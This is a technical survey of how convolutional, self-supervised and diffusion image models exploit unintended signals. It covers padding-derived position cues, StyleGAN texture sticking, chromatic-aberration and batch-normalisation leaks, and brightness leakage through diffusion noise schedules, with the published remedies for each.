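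Lin and colleagues found that the success of full convolution, seemingly the best remedy in this table, depended on the background. On a black background, zero padding continued the image seamlessly because black pixels have the value zero. On a grey background, full convolution with zeros scored 100% on the familiar arrangement and 4.8% on the swapped one. Repeating the edge pixels instead gave scores of 97% and 95%. Lin and colleagues also moved pairs of blocks straight down the image and recorded whether the network's answer changed. For every network they tried, it changed on at least 18% of the paths, so location affected all of them to some degree.

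On real photographs, Kayhan and van Gemert found that full convolution helped most when data were scarce. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images for each of 1,000 kinds of object, but made little difference with the full training set. In a small collection, objects of the same kind are more likely to share a location by accident.

Padding can also cause failures unrelated to any regularity in the training data. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that recognised a light in one frame of a video from a moving car but missed it in the next, although it was clearly visible in both. They gave the detector a blank image and found bright and dark lines in its internal values, spreading inwards from the borders. One line formed a band in which the detector was biased towards "background". A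 real traffic light inside this band scored 7%, far below the detection threshold, and moving the whole picture up or down raised the score. After they switched to padding that mirrors the pixels at the edge, the detector found traffic lights in the former blind spot.

Part of the problem was that the zero padding affected only some sides of the image. When a 3-pixel-wide filter moves two pixels at a time over a row of 224 with a zero at each end, it covers the zero on the left but stops at the last real pixel, before the zero on the right. At 225 pixels, it covers both. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers at 225 × 225 pixels instead of 224 × 224, the convention for years, without showing them any more of the picture. All five improved by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

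Language models can recover position from a comparable asymmetry. Nearly all are transformers, which combine information from different tokens by *attention*, a weighted average. An average ignores order, so attention alone could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Designers therefore normally add a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each token's place. Models without one can still learn word order from the *causal mask*, a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask hides the next token, which the model must predict, but it also means that the tenth token averages over ten items and the hundredth over a hundred. Suppose the first token is a marker that contributes 1, every other token contributes 0 and all the weights are equal. Token number *i* then receives 1/*i*, and later layers can compute *i* from that value.

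### Texture sticking

Position signals cause a different problem in networks that produce images. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network known for realistic faces. When its input changes gradually, the face can turn smoothly, but hair, fur and skin texture tend to stay at the same pixels while the head moves. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) called this *texture sticking* in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* and designed StyleGAN3 to eliminate it.

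"Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks" uses two tests to show that fine detail in StyleGAN2's images sticks to fixed pixel positions. The first test averages many images generated from slightly different inputs. If all the details moved with the head, the average would be evenly blurred, but with StyleGAN2 the fur stayed sharp. The second test cuts the same short column of pixels out of each frame of a video and places the columns side by side. Moving hair should produce a changing pattern, but StyleGAN2 produced horizontal streaks. The fault can't be seen in a single image, and the discriminator judges only single images, so training did not penalize it.

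StyleGAN2 starts from a grid of 4 × 4 cells and doubles the resolution again and again, adding finer detail each time. The intended mechanism is hierarchical: coarse layers place the head, and finer layers add hair wherever the head is. In practice, the coarse layers mostly controlled whether a detail appeared, while its exact place came from references that the finer layers should not have had. Karras and colleagues name four:

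- the image border, through padding;
- noise inputs, since the generator adds a random number to each pixel at every layer to vary fine detail, and these numbers belong to pixels and not to the head;
- positional encodings, which give a generator coordinates directly;
- aliasing, in which a signal too fine for the pixel grid turns into a false pattern that depends on the grid.

(Photographs also contain clues of their own, such as the colour fringes that lenses produce towards the edges.)

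Aliasing is the least obvious of the four, and it enters a generator in two places. One is the step that doubles the resolution. The simplest method repeats every pixel, so the row 1, 5, 2 becomes 1, 1, 5, 5, 2, 2, and the differences between neighbours are 0, 4, 0, −3, 0. Every other difference is zero, so a filter that compares neighbours can tell odd pixels from even ones, which gives it one binary digit of each pixel's coordinate. Going from 4 × 4 to 1,024 × 1,024 takes eight doublings, which give eight digits per axis, enough to number the 256 rows and 256 columns of pixels that each original cell becomes. Smoother methods of enlargement make the pattern fainter but don't remove it.

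The other place is the nonlinearity, a function that a network applies to every value after a convolution. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a wave that repeats every four pixels can have the values 1, 0, −1, 0. After ReLU these become 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25. If the wave moves by half a pixel, its values are 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, and the average after ReLU is 0.35. The wave's average brightness now depends on its position on the grid. This happens because ReLU puts sharp corners into the wave, which contain detail too fine for the grid to represent.

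Applying ReLU at double the resolution makes the average vary only between 0.30 and 0.33, about a quarter as much as at the original resolution. StyleGAN3 does this, then filters out the fine detail before returning to the original resolution.

These traces are very weak, but a convolution can multiply a faint pattern by a large weight, and the next layer can combine it with the faint pattern from another scale. Karras and colleagues report that the network can amplify even the slightest aliasing and build textures on it that stay fixed on the screen. Such textures can help during training because a fixed pattern is an easy starting point for realistic hair and doesn't make a still image look worse. Ordinary image-processing filters were too weak to prevent this, so StyleGAN3 needed filters that suppress unwanted frequencies by more than 100 decibels, a factor of 100,000 in amplitude. CycleGAN's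 hidden signal was also far too faint to see but strong enough for a network to use.

### Taking the references away one by one

To measure progress, Karras and colleagues compared two images. For one, they shifted the generator's input and then produced the image. For the other, they produced the image first and shifted it afterwards. In a perfectly equivariant network the two are identical. Their measure, in decibels, is

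10 × log₁₀(R² / E)

where R is the full range of brightness and E the average squared difference between the two images. At 16 decibels, the typical difference is about 40 brightness levels out of 256. At 63 decibels it is less than a fifth of one level.

They then changed StyleGAN2 step by step, training a new network after each change on photographs of faces in varying positions. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it, and the last two rows are the two finished versions of StyleGAN3.

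| Change | FID | Translation, dB | Rotation, dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 5.14 | – | – |
| Input made of waves | 4.79 | 16.23 | 10.81 |
| No noise inputs | 4.54 | 15.81 | 10.84 |
| Simpler generator | 5.21 | 19.47 | 10.41 |
| Margin around the image, better enlargement | 6.02 | 24.62 | 10.97 |
| Filtered nonlinearities | 6.35 | 30.60 | 10.81 |
| Stronger suppression of fine detail | 4.78 | 43.90 | 10.84 |
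| Input that can shift and turn | 4.64 | 45.20 | 10.61 |
| Separate filter settings for each layer | 4.62 | 63.01 | 13.12 |
| Version that also handles rotation | 4.50 | 66.65 | 40.48 |

The first change replaced StyleGAN2's fixed 4 × 4 starting grid with a set of waves, which can be shifted by any distance. The measurement requires such shifts, so the original network has no score. The margin keeps the padding zeros outside the picture by having each layer work on an area ten pixels larger on every side. The later steps mostly addressed aliasing. Lowering the highest frequency that most layers can pass on raised the score by 13 decibels. Setting the filters separately for each layer added another 18, because the coarsest layers had needed much stronger suppression than the rest.

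Image quality got worse before it improved. After the margin and the filtered nonlinearities were added, FID (where lower is better) was 6.35, compared with 5.14 for the unmodified StyleGAN2. The finished network scored 4.62, slightly better than the 4.79 it had with all its position references in place, so stopping at the intermediate result would have wrongly suggested that removing those references reduces quality.

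Noise inputs can contribute to texture sticking even when removing them brings no improvement. Removing them early in development changed translation equivariance from 16.23 to 15.81 decibels. Judged by this *ablation* (removing a component to see what depended on it) alone, the noise would seem irrelevant to texture sticking. But when Karras and colleagues put the noise back into the finished network, equivariance fell from 63.01 to 24.46 decibels.

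These numbers have two possible explanations. The early network may have had other references to use when the noise was removed, and the decibel scale may also have hidden the effect. In the finished network, the noise brings the average squared difference to 0.0036 of the squared range, while the early network had a total of 0.024 from all causes. If the noise contributed about as much there, it would have accounted for only 15% of the total, which the other faults could easily mask. Some of the final drop would have occurred anyway, because noise tied to the pixels stays in place when the input moves. Whatever the mix of causes, an unintended channel can look harmless if it is tested while others remain open.

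StyleGAN2's internal maps seem to record only how strong a feature is. In StyleGAN3, which cannot rely on a fixed grid for position, some maps contain regular wave patterns that follow the surface of the face. Karras and colleagues interpret these patterns as a coordinate system for attaching hair and skin, which would give the network positions relative to the head instead of the grid.

The teeth still did not move correctly when the head turned. Karras and colleagues suspect the discriminator, which they had left unchanged. It may have learned to score images higher when the front teeth are at certain pixels. The redesign also made training 42% slower for the version that handles only translation and 103% slower for the one that also handles rotation.

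### Defect or useful feature

Position information from padding helps with some tasks, such as segmenting street scenes taken from a car, where the road is at the bottom and the sky at the top. Islam and colleagues compared kinds of padding on such scenes in their 2021 follow-up. A strong segmentation network's overlap score was 74.0% when the padding was zeros, 73.9% when it was mirrored pixels and 69.1% when there was none. In the outermost 5% of the image, the scores were 72.6%, 71.9% and 63.7%. Padding therefore helped considerably, but zeros were only slightly better than mirrored pixels, mostly near the edge. Mirrored pixels worked better than zeros for recognising textures such as gravel or cloth, which look much the same everywhere in a picture. On one set of ground surfaces, ResNet-50 was right 85.0% of the time with mirrored pixels and 81.7% with zeros.

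Image generators provide stronger evidence that the position signal can be useful. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) designed *InfinityGAN* to generate landscapes of unlimited size. They gave StyleGAN2 a random starting grid instead of the fixed one, which left padding as its main source of position. When they also removed the padding, the network could no longer compose a plausible landscape, and its FID was 86.76. Adding a network that received explicit coordinates improved the FID to 11.03. The added network did more than pass on coordinates, so they may not account for the whole improvement, but the generator evidently needed some information about position to arrange a scene.

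A network that gets position from padding can fail on larger images. When Lin and colleagues used a zero-padded StyleGAN2 to generate images much larger than those in training, the areas near the border looked reasonable, but the centre filled with repetitive texture because it was too far from the padding to get position information.

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from it in many small steps, can depend on padding in the same way. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives a formula for what such a model should produce if each pixel is affected only by a small neighbourhood, including any padding zeros. According to the formula, a patch next to a corner becomes something the training images had next to that corner, while an interior patch can become any interior patch. For handwritten digits, the formula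 accounted for 94% of the variation in the output of a typical trained network. When Kamb and Ganguli replaced the zeros with circular padding, both the formula and the trained networks produced something more like a texture of pen strokes, with fewer recognisable digits. The zeros had been helping to hold the digits together, although nobody had added them for that purpose.

The pixel grid can be useful too. StyleGAN2 was marginally better than StyleGAN3 on portraits aligned so that the eyes are always at the same pixels (an FID of 2.70 versus 2.79), and slightly worse on unaligned faces (3.79 versus 3.67). These gaps could be chance, but they are in the expected direction. Karras and colleagues also mention pixel art, where jagged edges are part of the style. A generator that can shift its output smoothly by a fraction of a pixel is badly suited to drawing them.

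Zero padding can therefore help a network handle digits but also make it miss a traffic light. Kayhan and van Gemert sensibly argue that a network should use location where it distinguishes one thing from another, and that the difficulty is stopping it from using accidental correlations. When a task needs position, explicit coordinates have an advantage over padding because the designer can decide what they mean in a larger or cropped image. When it doesn't, designers can change the training instead of the padding. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on two differently cropped versions of each image and penalised any difference between the averages it computed for them. On a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the share of images whose predicted label stayed the same after a shift of up to eight pixels rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, while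 accuracy stayed at 72.6%. On the larger ImageNet collection, the share rose only from 89.5% to 90.2%.

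## Self-supervised vision: answers from colour fringes and batch statistics

In *self-supervised learning*, researchers train a network on an invented task, usually called a *pretext task*, whose correct answers can be derived from the data itself. They don't need the network's answers, only its internal values, or *features*, which they reuse for something else, such as detecting objects with few labelled examples. The pretext task is therefore useful only if a network has to learn about objects to solve it. If the network can solve it with a shortcut, it can score very well and still have poor features.

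### Patches and colour fringes

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut two patches out of a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They hoped that the network would have to learn to recognise parts of objects, since someone who recognises a cat's ear and mouth knows that the ear belongs above the mouth. They used 1.3 million photographs and ignored the labels.

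They expected some shortcuts. If the patches touched, a line or texture running across the boundary would reveal their relative position, so they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide. Long lines can still span a gap, so they also moved each patch at random by up to seven pixels.

They came across another shortcut when they looked up which patches had the most similar features. The matches should have shown similar things. Some instead came from the same place in their photographs, whatever they showed, and had similar colour fringes. The fringes come from *chromatic aberration*: a lens bends light of different colours by different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the image ends up slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. Suppose it is smaller by a fraction ε. A detail that the red and blue parts show at position p, measured from the centre of the image,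 then appears in green at (1 − ε)p. The offset between the colours is

s = −εp

This offset points towards the centre and grows with distance, so it reveals where the patch was. For two patches with offsets s₁ and s₂, the relative position is

p₂ − p₁ = (s₁ − s₂) / ε

and the network can find it without recognising anything. The offsets are tiny. If ε is 0.002, two patches side by side, with their centres 144 pixels apart, differ by about 0.3 pixels.

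To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. It was not very accurate overall, but on the best tenth of photographs its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they removed the colour difference between green and magenta (red plus blue), the error rose to 0.321. The remaining advantage over guessing may not come from the lens, since sky and ground also give clues to position, and selecting the best tenth of photographs would make any network look more accurate than it is.

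They removed the difference by calculating k = (2g − r − b)/6 for each pixel, where r, g and b are its red, green and blue values, and replacing these values with r + k, g − 2k and b + k. Where red and blue are equal, as at the edge of a grey object, all three values become (2r + g)/3 and the fringe turns grey. The alternative, *colour dropping*, kept one randomly chosen colour of each patch and replaced the other two with faint noise, so that there was no other colour to compare it with.

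Both remedies gave useful features. An object detector that started from them reached a mean average precision (the usual detection score) of 45.7% with the first remedy and 46.3% with colour dropping, compared with 39.8% from a random start. The network's accuracy on the pretext task was only 38.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Doersch and colleagues did not report a detector trained without either remedy, so their results don't show how much harm the fringes did.

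Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, measured the harm from shortcuts. Their network received nine shuffled tiles from a photograph and had to identify their order. They left gaps between the tiles, gave every tile the same average brightness and contrast, and shifted each tile's colour channels relative to one another by up to two pixels. They then retrained the network, leaving out one precaution at a time. Both columns are in per cent.

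| Missing precaution | Accuracy on the puzzle | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 98 | 47.7 |
| Equal brightness and contrast | 90 | 43.5 |
| Colour shifts | 89 | 51.1 |
| None | 88 | 52.6 |

Every shortcut made the network better at the puzzle and worse as a starting point for detection, but the gains and losses were not proportional. Unequal brightness raised puzzle accuracy by two points and lowered detection by nine, while the missing gaps raised puzzle accuracy by ten and lowered detection by five. Presumably the network could have solved most puzzles from their content anyway, but learned less about the content when it could use brightness. A shortcut can therefore do harm even if it barely raises pretext accuracy. The colour fringes did the least damage, and the difference of 1.5 points could be chance, since there is no measure of the variation between runs.

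Removing colour can also harm the features a network learns. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) describes a task in which a network could use the fringes to distinguish tiles from a shrunken copy of the whole image. Training on a mixture of colour and grey images improved the features, but removing all colour made them worse. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) therefore blurs the colour but not the brightness, which hides the fringes and keeps broad areas of colour.

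### How a batch reveals which images belong together

The next leak came from the network's own machinery. During training, a network processes images in groups called batches. *Batch normalisation* takes all the outputs of one filter across a batch, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replaces each output x with

γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned. This keeps the values in a convenient range and makes deep networks easier to train. It also makes the result for one image depend on the others. If three images give 1, 3 and 5, the 3 becomes 0 (leaving out γ and β). If they give 3, 5 and 7, it becomes −1.22.

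He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, found that this spoiled a matching task. Their method, MoCo, takes two random crops of each photograph. A network turns one crop into a list of numbers q, called the query, and a slowly updated copy of the network turns the other into a key, k₊. The query has to resemble its own key more than it resembles the keys of other photographs, of which there can be 65,536. The loss is

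−log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

where the dot product measures similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the keys, right and wrong. Training of this kind is called *contrastive*. Since two crops may show different parts of a dog, the network was supposed to match them by learning what they have in common.

With batch normalisation, there is an easier way:

1. He and colleagues divided each batch of 256 photographs among eight processors, 32 to each, and every processor calculated its own μ and σ.
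2. The queries and keys on one processor came from the same 32 photographs, so their means and standard deviations were similar.
3. These statistics can leave a mark on every image. Suppose a filter's output is 0 somewhere in each image, for instance in a blank area. After normalisation, that 0 becomes −μ/σ, which might be −2 on one processor and −3 on another.
4. The wrong keys came from earlier batches with other statistics. The right key was therefore the only one with the same mark as the query.

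The blank area is only an illustration, because He and colleagues did not trace the signal inside the network. But they did show that it quickly raised accuracy on the matching task above 99.9%. They also tested the features by giving each test photograph the label of the training photographs with the most similar features, and accuracy on that test soon fell.

The remedy, *shuffling*, keeps batch normalisation but redistributes the photographs among the processors before computing the keys, then restores their order. A photograph's query and key then get their statistics from different groups. With eight processors, only about four of the 31 other photographs in the group are the same both times. This stopped the rapid overfitting to the matching task, and a simple classifier trained on the features reached 60.6% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An older version of the task takes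 all its keys, including the right answers, from earlier batches, so a query and its key never share a batch. That version never had the problem, which is good evidence for the explanation.

In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019), Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues had met a similar problem when training a network to predict one part of an image from another. Batch normalisation made the features of large networks worse, and they suspected that it leaked information about the hidden part. They switched to *layer normalisation*, which uses only values from the same example, and gained about two percentage points. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists two further remedies: calculating the statistics over all processors together, or using running averages from earlier batches for the keys. The first suits methods that take their wrong keys from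 the current batch, because every key is then normalised with the same statistics.

### Did BYOL depend on the batch?

Contrastive methods need wrong keys because without them a network could match every query to its key perfectly by giving the same output for every image. This is known as *collapse*. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind published BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which has no wrong keys. A network with an extra part, the predictor, is trained to predict what a slowly updated copy of the network outputs for another crop of the same image. A constant output would solve this task perfectly, yet BYOL learned good features.

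Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020) attributed BYOL's ability to avoid collapse, in which a network gives nearly the same output for every image, to batch normalisation. Engineers at the AI company had accidentally left batch normalisation out of the small networks at the end of their version of BYOL, and the features it learned were no better than those of an untrained network. After ten passes through a small dataset, a classifier trained on the features was right 57.7% of the time with batch normalisation, 28.3% without it and 29.4% with layer normalisation, compared with 28.8% for an untrained network. Without batch normalisation, the outputs for different images had a similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. With it, the similarity was 0.88 for crops of the same image and 0.27 for different images.

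Imbue's explanation was that batch normalisation subtracts whatever the images in a batch have in common, so their outputs cannot all be equal. In effect, it contrasts each image with the average of the others. On this account, BYOL is a contrastive method that depends on the batch as an unintended channel. Doersch and colleagues had already used batch normalisation to fix a similar problem. Their patch network got stuck, with some layers' values at zero and equal probabilities for all eight positions, until they added batch normalisation to make the values vary between examples.

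But removing batch normalisation takes away both information about other images and the rescaling that keeps a deep network trainable. Richemond, Grill and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, separated the two effects in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020). They trained four versions of a large network on ImageNet and measured how well a simple classifier could use each version's features.

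| Version of BYOL | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 74.3 |
| No normalisation | 0.1 |
| No normalisation, corrected starting values | 65.7 |
| Group normalisation and weight standardisation | 73.9 |

An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories, so Imbue's observation was right. For the third version, Richemond and colleagues ran one batch through the network before training, recorded its statistics and chose starting values that had the same rescaling effect. During training, no image could affect another's output, but the network did not collapse. The fourth version rescales each image's values in groups of filters and also rescales the network's weights. It doesn't compare images either, and it nearly matched the original.

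This shows that BYOL doesn't need batch statistics. The failure with layer normalisation, which had looked like evidence for Imbue's view, must have had another cause. Imbue had already noticed that BYOL could learn something without batch normalisation after a change of optimiser, though much less well. Ordinary BYOL may still use batch statistics when they are available. Richemond and colleagues also adjusted several training settings for the fourth version, so the small remaining gap is a poor measure of how much those statistics contribute.

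In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) tried to explain what prevents collapse by examining the predictor and the rule that gradients do not pass through the copy. *LeJEPA* (2025) treats it as established that the predictor and the copy mainly serve to prevent collapse.

### How current methods avoid these leaks

Most image encoders, the networks that turn images into features, are now vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) finds that nearly all the encoders used in robotics are of this type. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, so the encoder itself no longer mixes information between images. However, *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses batch normalisation in the small network between the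 encoder and the loss.

Methods that compare the images in a batch now tend to do so explicitly. DINOv2, a widely used family of encoders, trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, much as BYOL does. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), it normalises the copy's outputs across the batch with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which spreads the images evenly over the possible outputs so that they cannot all get the same one. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the same step in the public recipe for DINOv2's successor, DINOv3. *LeJEPA* instead prevents collapse with an added loss term, so it can do without the predictor and the copy.

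Colour changes have become routine too. The DINOv3 recipe randomly alters colours, turns some crops grey and blurs others. In *Learning to Perceive "Where"*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) revived the task of predicting relative position as an addition to existing methods. They keep the two crops apart, resize them to a fixed size and change the colours of each independently. ImageNet accuracy rose from 61.1% to 66.1% for a recent version of MoCo, but only from 72.8% to 73.0% for DINO. But changing hue or brightness does not realign the green channel with the red and blue, so colour fringes could survive unless the changes include turning crops grey.

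Traces of the camera remain in current encoders. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simple classifier could tell how an image was taken and processed from the features of 47 encoders. It detected compression, sharpening and resizing best from encoders trained to match images with captions, in some cases with over 80% accuracy, and generally worst from self-supervised ones. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to the strong image alterations in self-supervised training, though the groups also differ in their objectives and data. They also repeated the kind of search that had exposed the colour fringes in 2015. With CLIP, which learned from captions, 70% of a photograph's ten closest matches came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2. Even with the central 95% of every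 photograph covered, the encoders' features still predicted camera settings well above chance.

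## Diffusion models: brightness read from the signal left in the noise

Up to version 2.1, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced pictures of medium brightness even when prompted for solid black. At the highest noise level used in training, the noise should have hidden the image completely, but a trace remained, and the network learned to infer the image's brightness from it. The model generates new pictures from pure noise, which contains no such trace, so they came out at medium brightness.

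### How a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. For each training example, a program takes an image x₀, draws random noise ε of the same size and mixes them:

x = a·x₀ + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

The proportions depend on a step number, usually from 1 to 1,000. At step 1 the mixture is almost all image, and at step 1,000 it is almost all noise. The list of proportions is called the *noise schedule*. The network receives the mixture, the step number and normally a caption, and is trained to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the image, because subtracting the noise from the mixture leaves the image.

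Generation runs in the opposite direction. The program gives the network pure noise, uses its prediction to form a rough estimate of an image, moves the noise part of the way towards that estimate and repeats this at a lower noise level. It usually takes 25 to 50 of the 1,000 steps. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image called the *latent*, which in version 1 has 64 × 64 positions with four numbers at each. A separate network turns the finished latent into an image.

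### Reading the average

Lin, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance found the leak and described it in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023). At the last training step of Stable Diffusion, the input was

0.068265·x₀ + 0.997667·ε

At any one position the image is undetectable. A brightness of 1 shifts the value by 0.068, while the noise typically shifts it by about 1. But the network can average over all the positions. The noise in an average of 64 × 64 = 4,096 independent values has a standard deviation of

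0.998 / √4,096 = 0.998 / 64 ≈ 0.0156

Averaging does not shrink the image's contribution if the whole image has a brightness of 1. The average still shifts by 0.068, which is 4.4 standard deviations, so the network can read the brightness easily. (The four numbers at each position do not correspond exactly to brightness, but the average of each one leaks in the same way.)

The average of pure noise is always close to zero, which in training would have meant an image of medium brightness. If brightness has a standard deviation of 1 across training images, the best estimate of it from an average m is about 13.9 × m. For pure noise, m is typically 0.0156 above or below zero, so the estimates have a standard deviation of only about 0.22 instead of 1.

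Prompting for a black picture does little to correct this, because the leak is usually more precise than the words. Suppose the network can infer from a caption mentioning black that the brightness is −1, give or take 0.5. From the leak, it can infer the brightness to within 0.0156 / 0.068 ≈ 0.23. Weighting each source by its precision gives the leak 83% of the weight, so if the leak seems to indicate 0, the estimate is only −0.17. The caption numbers are invented, but the result agrees with Lin and colleagues' observation that the average brightness of generated images was always around 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, whatever the prompt.

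Only the broadest features of an image leak in this way. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues, 2023) explains this by comparing the strength of the image and the noise at each level of detail. White noise is equally strong at every level, while the power in photographs falls with the square of the spatial frequency, so most of it is in broad patterns. The last noising step therefore hides edges and texture completely, but not the average colour or the difference between a bright sky and dark ground. Later denoising steps don't correct the mistake, because the network has also learned to preserve these broad features while it removes the noise.

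Brightness can affect the content too. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion that kept its noise schedule. For the prompt "completely black", the model added white areas that brought the average brightness back to the middle. In other pictures, it gave the background an opposing colour or gave hair and clothes colours that contradicted the prompt.

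### Putting a trace back

If the network reads brightness from the trace, adding an artificial trace to the starting noise should change the brightness of the picture. Everaert and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, without retraining it. For the prompt "A glass on the beach", they chose an average value for one of the latent's four channels, multiplied it by the usual 0.068 and mixed it into the noise. The pictures consistently became lighter or darker, or took on the chosen colour. This is more direct evidence than the model's tendency towards medium brightness, which could have had other causes.

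The same method helped models that others had fine-tuned on a particular style. One had learned from pictures of Pokémon on white backgrounds but often failed to produce a white background. It did produce white backgrounds when given a trace modelled on 50 of those pictures. The method is limited for general use because drawing the trace at random makes the brightness vary more, but regardless of the prompt.

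The experience of Ossa and colleagues with SDXL also fits the calculation. They describe noise levels by the ratio of noise to image, which is 0.998 / 0.068 ≈ 14.6 at the last step of the original schedule. Their usual latent has 104 × 152 positions, so a brightness of 1 shifts the average by

√(104 × 152) / 14.6 ≈ 8.6 standard deviations

Larger images make the leak easier to read because they have more positions to average. They retrained their model with much stronger noise and found that, somewhere between a ratio of 136 and one of 317, it stopped behaving as if a trace of the signal remained. At those ratios the shift is 0.9 and 0.4 standard deviations, about where the average stops being informative.

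### Closing the leak

Lin and colleagues made four changes:

1. They rescaled the schedule so that a falls to exactly zero at the last step and keeps its old value at the first.
2. They changed what the network predicts. When the input is pure noise, a network can predict the noise by copying its input, and learns nothing about images. The new target, a·ε − b·x₀, becomes −x₀ at the last step, so the network has to predict an image from the caption alone.
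3. They made generation start at the last step. Some common programs did not. With ten steps out of 1,000, for example, they started at step 901, where the network had learned to expect even more of the image.
4. They reduced the contrast of *classifier-free guidance*, a method that exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Once the leak had gone, it tended to overexpose pictures.

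They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further with these changes, and trained a second copy on the same data without them. Both models generated images for 10,000 captions. The table gives the FID (lower is better) and the Inception Score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images.

| Model | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official version | 23.76 | 32.84 |
| Further training, no changes | 22.96 | 34.11 |
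| Further training, all four changes | 21.66 | 36.16 |

The corrected model's FID was 2.1 points better than the official version's, but further training alone accounted for 0.8 of that. The remaining 1.3 points are a modest gain, and the table doesn't show which change produced it. The pictures show the effect on brightness more clearly. When asked for a solid black background, the corrected model produced one and the copy without the changes did not.

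An earlier remedy, offset noise, hides the trace with more noise rather than removing it. It adds the same random number, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every position in a channel. This raises the standard deviation of the noise's average from 0.0156 to about 0.101, so a brightness of 1 shifts the average by only 0.7 standard deviations and the network learns to disregard it. Adding noise to CycleGAN's generated maps worked the same way. Lin and colleagues object that offset noise may produce pictures that are too bright or too dark, because it no longer matches the theory behind the generation process.

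Other developers worked around the flaw in existing models. *One More Step* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) added a step before the usual ones and left the original network unchanged. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), a version of SDXL that needs only a few steps, kept the old schedule but replaced the input at the last training step with pure noise. The paper reports that the flaw does the most harm when there are few steps. The leak may also affect audio models. *DPM-TSE* (2023), a model that isolates one sound from a recording, adopted the corrected schedule on the grounds that a leftover signal might prevent complete silence.

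### Flow-based models

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use *rectified flow*. As Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, set it out, the mixture is

x = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

and the network predicts the direction from one ingredient to the other, ε − x₀. At t = 1 the image's share is exactly zero, so the formula itself has no leak. The correct prediction at that point uses the average of all images that fit the prompt, whatever the noise looks like.

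A network may still predict badly at pure noise (t = 1) if it sees too few training examples there. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training recipes, and the best overall drew t from a distribution that concentrates on the middle and vanishes at both ends. It gives only about two training examples in a million a t above 0.99. Developers often shift training towards noisier values for large images, which helps, but pure noise remains rare. At t = 0.98, brightness still shifts the average of a 128 × 128 latent by 2.6 standard deviations, so the network is right to use that average. It then has to learn from hardly any examples to stop relying on the average at t = 1.

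Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Rectified Flow with Boundary Conditions* that trained flow networks often violate the conditions that should hold at the two ends of the path from noise to image. Building the conditions into the network improved FID on ImageNet from 6.87 to 6.32. But their evidence mostly concerns the clean end, and they did not measure brightness. Flow-based training removes the original cause, but some dependence on the average could remain.

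### What the starting noise decides

Many pictures fit a given prompt, and the starting noise is meant to select one of them. With the usual samplers, the same prompt and noise always give the same picture. Recent experiments show that a small part of the noise determines most of the composition.

Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, split the noise of four large flow models into a coarse part (the averages of 2 × 2 blocks) and a fine part (the remainder). They redrew one part, kept the other and compared the early image estimates with those of the original run, after subtracting what all pictures for the prompt have in common. The similarity was between 0.86 and 0.98 when they redrew the fine part, where 1 is a perfect match, and within 0.04 of zero when they redrew the coarse part.

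The models fixed the composition while the noise level t was still above 0.9, for much the same reason that brightness leaked. Broad patterns vary far more between pictures than fine ones, so they emerge from the noise first. Samplers with few steps cross this range in one or two large jumps, and often produce a different person or layout than a full-length run from the same noise. Giving them the correct intermediate state near t = 0.9 reduced their distance from the full-length result by 25–52%.

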